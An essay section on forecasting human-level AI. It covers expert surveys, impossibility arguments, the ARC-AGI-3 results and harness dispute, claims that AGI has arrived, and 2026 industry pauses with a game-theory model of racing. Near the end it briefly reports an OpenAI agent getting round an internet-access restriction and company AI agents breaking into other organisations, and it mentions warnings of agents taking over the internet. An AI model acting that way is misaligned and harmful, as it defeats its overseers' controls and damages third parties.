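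Forecasters who expect early dates acknowledge some obstacles. Lifland thought in August that a shortage of training data might lengthen his timelines slightly. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, suggested that unreliable judgment or misaligned goals could become the limiting factor for AI coders, however skilled they were. He thought the group's model was overconfident and cut its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Hassabis said in April, despite his date of 2028 or 2029, that systems still could not learn continuously from experience, lost track of information over long tasks and made basic logical errors.

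Money and the physical world also impose limits. The training budgets in Cotra's forecast could not keep doubling once a training run cost a noticeable share of the economy. Research in physics, chemistry and biology requires experiments, which can't be rushed. This matters less for a forecast of AI that does office work than for one that includes every physical job.

### Who was asked, and when

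Differences in definition explain only part of the disagreement. The safety leaders' definition borrows AI Impacts' wording for full automation of labor (FAOL), but covers 90% of roles instead of every occupation. The safety leaders' median was 2033, while the AI researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave 2098 for FAOL and 2042 for HLMI. The last tenth of occupations might take a long time to automate, but that probably doesn't account for the whole 65-year gap.

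Selection probably explains much of the rest. The summit's organisers invited people who had built careers on preventing disasters, and few people who think AGI is a century away choose such careers. One critic of the survey estimated that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject.

Profession seems to matter much less. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on its panel, only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Across all the panel's questions, roughly half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. So even if the institute could identify its best forecaster, that person would probably still give a wide range of dates.

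The date of the survey also matters. The safety leaders answered in February 2026 and the panel that spring, both months before METR's report on Anthropic. Between August and November, Lifland moved his median to a date about three years sooner, largely because of that report. Nobody has yet asked the panel whether the report would change its forecast too.

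## Whether the "if" is settled, 2022 to 2026

In 2026, most people who gave dates for human-level AI assumed that it could be built. A few researchers still argue that no computer can reach it. Others accept that it is possible but think that language models won't lead to it, that it has already arrived, or that people may decide not to build it. Of these views, only the claim that it is impossible would put the probability of its arrival at zero.

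### Can a computer model a mind?

Lucas, Dreyfus and Penrose each started from something people can do, such as seeing that a mathematical statement is true. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, started from the kind of thing a brain is. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) argues roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system.
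2. In a complex system the parts, and the ways they affect each other, keep changing. What the system does next depends on its history and surroundings.
3. A computer can run only mathematical models. Nobody can write down or solve exact equations for such a system, and a statistical model works only if new cases resemble the ones it learned from. Complex systems keep producing cases that don't.
4. So no computer can match human intelligence.

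A conversation is "complex" in this sense because each remark changes which replies make sense, and people make up words as they go. A jet engine is only complicated, since its parts keep the same functions and engineers can therefore predict what it will do. Landgrebe and Smith accept that AI works well where patterns are stable.

The third step conflates predicting a system with performing as well as it does. Nobody can predict the weather on a given day next year, but a weather model can generate a year of realistic weather. Similarly, definitions such as HLMI require only that a machine tell a patient something a good nurse might say, not that it predict what a particular nurse will say.

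In a 2019 paper, *There is no General AI: Why Turing machines cannot pass the Turing test*, Landgrebe and Smith had also made a testable claim, that mathematics rules out programming a machine to master human dialogue. Six years later, GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test. A longer conversation does move further from anything in the training data, and they could say so in reply. But their argument specifies no length, so they would have to explain why a machine could pass for five minutes but not for five hours.

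Their argument about change is stronger. A model that finished training in 2024 has no information about 2026 unless somebody retrains it or gives it a way to look things up. This is a real weakness, but many researchers who think human-level AI is possible also criticize it, and they treat it as a problem to solve.

### A proof about learning from examples

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and colleagues published a more formal argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They allow that thinking may be a kind of computation. What they deny is that engineers can get hold of that computation by training a machine on examples of human behaviour. They imagine an engineer with perfect data, as much of it as she wants, and any learning method she likes:

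1. She collects pairs, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it.
2. From these she must find a program, no longer than a set limit, that picks suitable behaviour noticeably more often than guessing would.
3. Suppose she had a method that did this in a reasonable time for every possible pattern of behaviour. She could then use it to tell data that some short program fits perfectly from data that no short program fits better than chance.
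4. Telling those apart is "NP-hard". A fast way to do it would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems, and most computer scientists believe there are none.
5. So, if most computer scientists are right, she has no such method.

Her difficulty is finding a good program, rather than getting enough data. A manageable number of examples would expose nearly all the bad programs, but there are 2^300, or about 10^90, possible programs of 300 binary digits. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so she can't try them all.

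The proof requires the program only to beat guessing, so it already covers a machine that is merely good enough in practice. The problem is the word "every" in the third step. An NP-hardness proof concerns the worst case, so it shows that any fast method will fail on some pattern of behaviour, but not that the human pattern is one of them. Finding the shortest route through a set of towns is also NP-hard, yet delivery companies plan good routes every morning, and in 2006 researchers found a provably shortest route through 85,900 points.

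The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy made this objection in a 2024 reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He argued that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how situations and behaviour are related. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the biases of the particular learning system. Neural networks find some patterns far more easily than others, so the worst case doesn't matter if human behaviour consists mostly of the easy ones.

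There is some reason to think so. People don't behave in ways designed to hide the pattern, unlike the output of a good cipher, which no known method can predict better than chance. Children also pick up a language within a few years. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution has prepared children's brains, but evolution was itself a search, so unless it was extraordinarily lucky, a search can find the human pattern.

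The proof also describes how the work grows as situations become larger, but it doesn't give a number of years for any particular size. Van Rooij and colleagues regard existing AI systems as "decoys" that only look like human thought. Even if they are right, a decoy that did every job better and more cheaply than people would still be HLMI.

### How many researchers say "never"

Few researchers now say that human-level AI is impossible, though the evidence for this is thin. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, four of the 103 respondents (3.9%) gave that answer. If the respondents were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 10%, but it isn't clear that they were. Playtech reports that Cybernews questioned them online between 1 and 9 October, that having contributed to a preprint was enough to qualify, and that 43.7% were from Europe and only 21.4% from North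 America.

The 41% who chose "never" at Dartmouth in 2006 were judging a far more demanding standard than the one Cybernews used, so the two figures can't show how many people changed their minds.

Cybernews also asked about recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI with little human help. Of the respondents, 26.2% thought this already existed, and 2.9% (three people) said it would never happen.

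For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about the same process in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They report in their summary that the researchers agreed it was possible, but two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea, and 16 gave technical reasons to doubt that it would lead to explosive growth. The researchers widely agreed that AI could improve itself, but agreed much less about how far or how fast.

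Staff at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could have the kind of idea that changes a field, since even experts can't tell in advance which ideas will. Company staff said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be wrong. Some of them admitted that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies. An academic said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

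Field and colleagues invited 182 people, chose many of them because they had published on the subject, and deliberately included some contrarians. Their interviews are useful for understanding people's reasons, but the result of 23 out of 25 can't be generalized to the whole field.

### Are language models the wrong route?

Yann LeCun, who helped to develop neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has no doubt that machines can reach human level. He doubts that language models will. One of his arguments is about errors. A language model writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time, and if each has a chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n words stays on course is

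(1 − e)^n

With e at 0.1%, a 1,000-word answer comes out right 37% of the time and a 5,000-word answer less than 1% of the time. This holds only if mistakes are never corrected. A system that rereads its work or runs its code can correct mistakes. If it corrected 99% of them, the 5,000-word answer would be right about 95% of the time. AI systems now finish software tasks that take a skilled person many hours, which would be hard to explain if their errors simply accumulated.

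LeCun also argues that text is too poor a source for machines to learn from. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, taking in roughly two million bytes a second through the eyes. That comes to about 10^14 bytes, comparable to all the text that companies use to train their largest models. He concludes that machines need to learn from something like video how the world responds to their actions, and he calls the result a "world model".

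In 2025 most academics seemed to agree with him about the method. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had convened 24 researchers to write a report on the field, and 475 people answered its accompanying survey. Fortune (2025) reported that more than three quarters thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* gives the figure as 76%, counting both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". According to The Decoder, the panel thought existing systems were bad at long-term planning, could not learn continuously, and could not remember particular events the way people do.

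The 76% figure comes from a question about whether scaling would work, though people often quote it as if those researchers thought AGI was far away or impossible. A researcher could call scaling "very unlikely" to work and still expect AGI in 2030 by another method. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), for example, the AI critic Gary Marcus predicts that language models will probably never bring the revolution their developers promised, but that AGI could.

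The 2026 results weaken part of this case. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that come without instructions, so players must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all of them. The best score under standard conditions was 7.8% when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were, how they affected each other and which moves to make in what order. In one maze game, in a version of the test that let it write code, it made separate programs to find a path, handle combat and track the guards. These are world models of a sort, and they came from a system descended from the language models that LeCun dismissed.

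ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, had expected AI to need many more moves than people even after it could finish the games. But with OpenAI's memory features switched on, Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of the levels.

But the games have fixed rules and definite endings, while calming a toddler or repairing an old boiler has neither. The games are also played on a grid, so they don't test how well a system handles the physical world, which is mainly what LeCun had in mind.

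It is also unclear who has won the argument about scaling, because nobody defined "current approaches". Companies began training models to reason at length only in the months around the AAAI survey. The 76% look too pessimistic if that training counts as a current approach, but if it was a new idea, they can say the field needed one.

In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% still thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence required a breakthrough.

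A breakthrough may not take long, and AI might help find it. Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of work too dependent on insight to forecast. According to Inc. Russia, the first version of the November 2026 proof of the hypothesis contained over 17 million lines of machine-checkable reasoning. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, had not accepted it by the end of that month.

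In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) recalls that AI researchers used to find repeatedly that their methods worked worse in the real world than they had hoped. Lately, he writes, some methods have worked much better than anyone expected. He now finds it very hard to name a concrete task that his colleagues would confidently say AI won't be able to do for a long time.

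The dispute over method mostly changes the predicted date. Suppose human-level AI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2035 if current methods are enough, and a 20% chance if they are not. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that current methods are enough gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55% by 2035. Someone who shares the AAAI majority's doubts and puts that chance at 20% gets 34%. Both could still be 95% sure it will arrive eventually.

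### Has it already arrived?

Some people think the argument is over because AGI is already here. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued this in an October 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. Earlier AI systems each did one thing, while the new models could discuss almost any topic, in many languages, and do tasks that nobody had specifically trained them for. On this view, "general" describes breadth, so a system can be general and still make a lot of mistakes, much as the first computers were general-purpose although they were slow and kept breaking down.

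The claim became much more prominent after Astra's release. On 6 September 2026, Jensen Huang, CEO of the chip company Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, speaking for himself, said, "I do think we're there." Neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out.

Forrester quotes Marcus's reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". According to Fortune (2026), Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial reason to make the claim. He clearly did, since Astra had trained on Nvidia's chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that the same announcement included a promise of several hundred thousand more. Huang may still be right, but given this interest, his word is weak evidence without a definition.

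The strongest piece of evidence was Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, which OpenAI gave as 99.9%. That figure depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets every model keep whatever written notes it chooses. It scored 99.9% with a second harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch story had compared the 99.9% with the earlier model's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

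It is debatable which harness is fairer. People remember their reasoning between moves, so it seems harsh to take a machine's away, but ARC Prize thinks a real AGI should manage with the standard harness. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% by 17 November, and models from Google and Anthropic above 97%. It also lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, so these are probably not standard-harness scores.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it declined to call Astra AGI. It did not adopt a stricter standard to do so. Months before Astra, Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* quoted Lukas Donkers, a developer of the test's games, as saying that passing the test wouldn't show that AGI had arrived, though failing it would show that it hadn't.

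Passing a test like that is still evidence of AGI. Suppose you thought there was a 10% chance that Astra was AGI, that an AGI would certainly pass, and that a lesser system had a 30% chance of passing. After a pass, your estimate should rise to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or 27%. ARC Prize is right that a pass isn't proof, but it should change the estimate substantially.

Astra's other results varied more. AGI Society lists scores of 97.6% on very hard mathematics, 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It also notes that OpenAI's proposed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, came from a different, more capable internal model. Combining the best results of several systems doesn't show that any one of them is general.

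The definition of HLMI also requires machines to be cheaper than human workers, and in September Astra wasn't cheaper at this task. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for about 1,470 attempts, far more than one for each game in the test.

Marcus prefers a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage drew up for a bet at the end of 2024. The tasks include following the plot of a film the system has never seen, writing 10,000 lines of reliable code and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. They agreed that doing eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester's complaint that Marcus had switched to this list from an easier definition seems unfair, because the list is older and people who had seen the bet knew what he would ask for. A better objection is that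 most people couldn't do eight of the tasks either.

So the answer in late 2026 depended on who was judging:

| Judge or standard | Had AGI, or human-level AI, arrived? |
|---|---|
| Huang and Brockman | Yes, with no definition |
| Forrester's criteria of August 2025 | Yes |
| The 103 researchers in the Cybernews poll | 22.3% said yes |
| ARC Prize | Not enough evidence |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Open until the end of 2027 |
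| HLMI | No; machines still can't do every task more cheaply |

A forecaster who gave a 70% chance of "AGI by the end of 2026" would get a good Brier score of 0.09 from the judges at the top of the table and a bad one of 0.49 from those at the bottom, regardless of how well she understood AI.

People are still making forecasts of this kind. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that Benaich doesn't define it, although he normally grades his predictions with some care. He counted two of the previous year's ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and his rule is that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. He can't apply that rule to "AGI 2027" because it has no conditions.

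Even with a good definition, people outside a company can't tell whether its system qualifies if they can't see it. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep AI that could do AI research in-house, and only a fifth expected a public release. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a commercially available system, so a system with the required abilities could exist well before it met that definition.

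### Whether people choose to build it

In the Cybernews poll, 39.2% of researchers wanted companies to slow down work on the most advanced systems, and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. Together they made up more than half of those polled, while 3.9% thought AGI was impossible. For most of the researchers, then, whether people will keep developing AI is a serious "if". Chalmers had set that question aside in his argument as a possible defeater.

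OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in August in the training it used to prepare its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of its agents got round a restriction on internet access. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

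All these pauses followed security failures, including break-ins at other organisations by the companies' own AI agents. They show that a company can stop for its own reasons, but not that it would stay stopped while a rival caught up. They were also short. GPT-6.2 was on ARC Prize's list less than eight weeks after OpenAI announced its September pause.

Amodei called for a slowdown in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Business Today's *Machine vs. man*, he warned that AI agents could take over the internet within six months and proposed a three-step plan. The Indian news agency ANI listed the steps as placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Altman and Musk publicly agreed with him.

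Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. But evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves. The other two steps would, but no company can take them alone.

Sceptics have long suspected that such warnings are advertising. Kristian Kersting, a German AI researcher, told Fortune in 2025 that companies had made big investments that "have to pay off", and that talk of danger made them look like the only ones fit to handle the technology. This fits 2026 less well. Business Today reported that investors sold shares after the call for a slowdown, while OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public.

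Huang said that no slowdown would happen, and many of the people Field and colleagues interviewed described the pressures against one. A startup founder said that companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year", so they have to keep showing investors growth, and holding back a model is expensive. Someone at a leading company thought checking whether everybody was obeying a limit would be a nightmare, and others expected enforcement to require intolerable levels of surveillance.

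Conitzer worked out when competition really does force everyone's hand. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the player who does it, and causes expected damage r to both. If the dangers add up, the payoffs (yours first) are:

| | The other starts | The other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| You start | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| You don't | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

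Starting adds 1 − r to your result whatever the other player does, so if r is below 1, both players start. If r is between ½ and 1, both end up worse off than if neither had started, which is the prisoner's dilemma. If r is above 1, starting hurts you more than it helps, so neither player starts, even without an agreement.

Conitzer then supposes that the dangers don't add up at all, because if one such process would destroy everything, a second can't make it any worse. With r at 1.5, the payoffs become:

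| | The other starts | The other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| You start | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −1.5 |
| You don't | −1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Each player does best to hold back if the other will, but to start if the other will, because the damage is then coming anyway and starting at least brings the benefit. He compares this to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if living alone, but each might if the neighbour will anyway. "They will build it anyway" is a good reason to start only because both sides believe it, so an agreement that both sides trusted could hold without either making a sacrifice.

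That is encouraging, but in the model both players have the same view of the danger, and in 2026 the real companies and governments plainly didn't. Suppose one player thinks r is 0.25 and the other thinks it is 1.5. The first starts whatever the other does. In the second table, the worried player then does better by starting too (−0.5 against −1.5). One optimist is therefore enough to get everyone to start, and the more companies and governments there are in the race, the more likely it is that at least one is an optimist.

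A slowdown could still delay the date considerably. If a milestone is two years off and companies agree to work at half speed, it becomes four years off. But no pause by OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026 lasted more than a few months.
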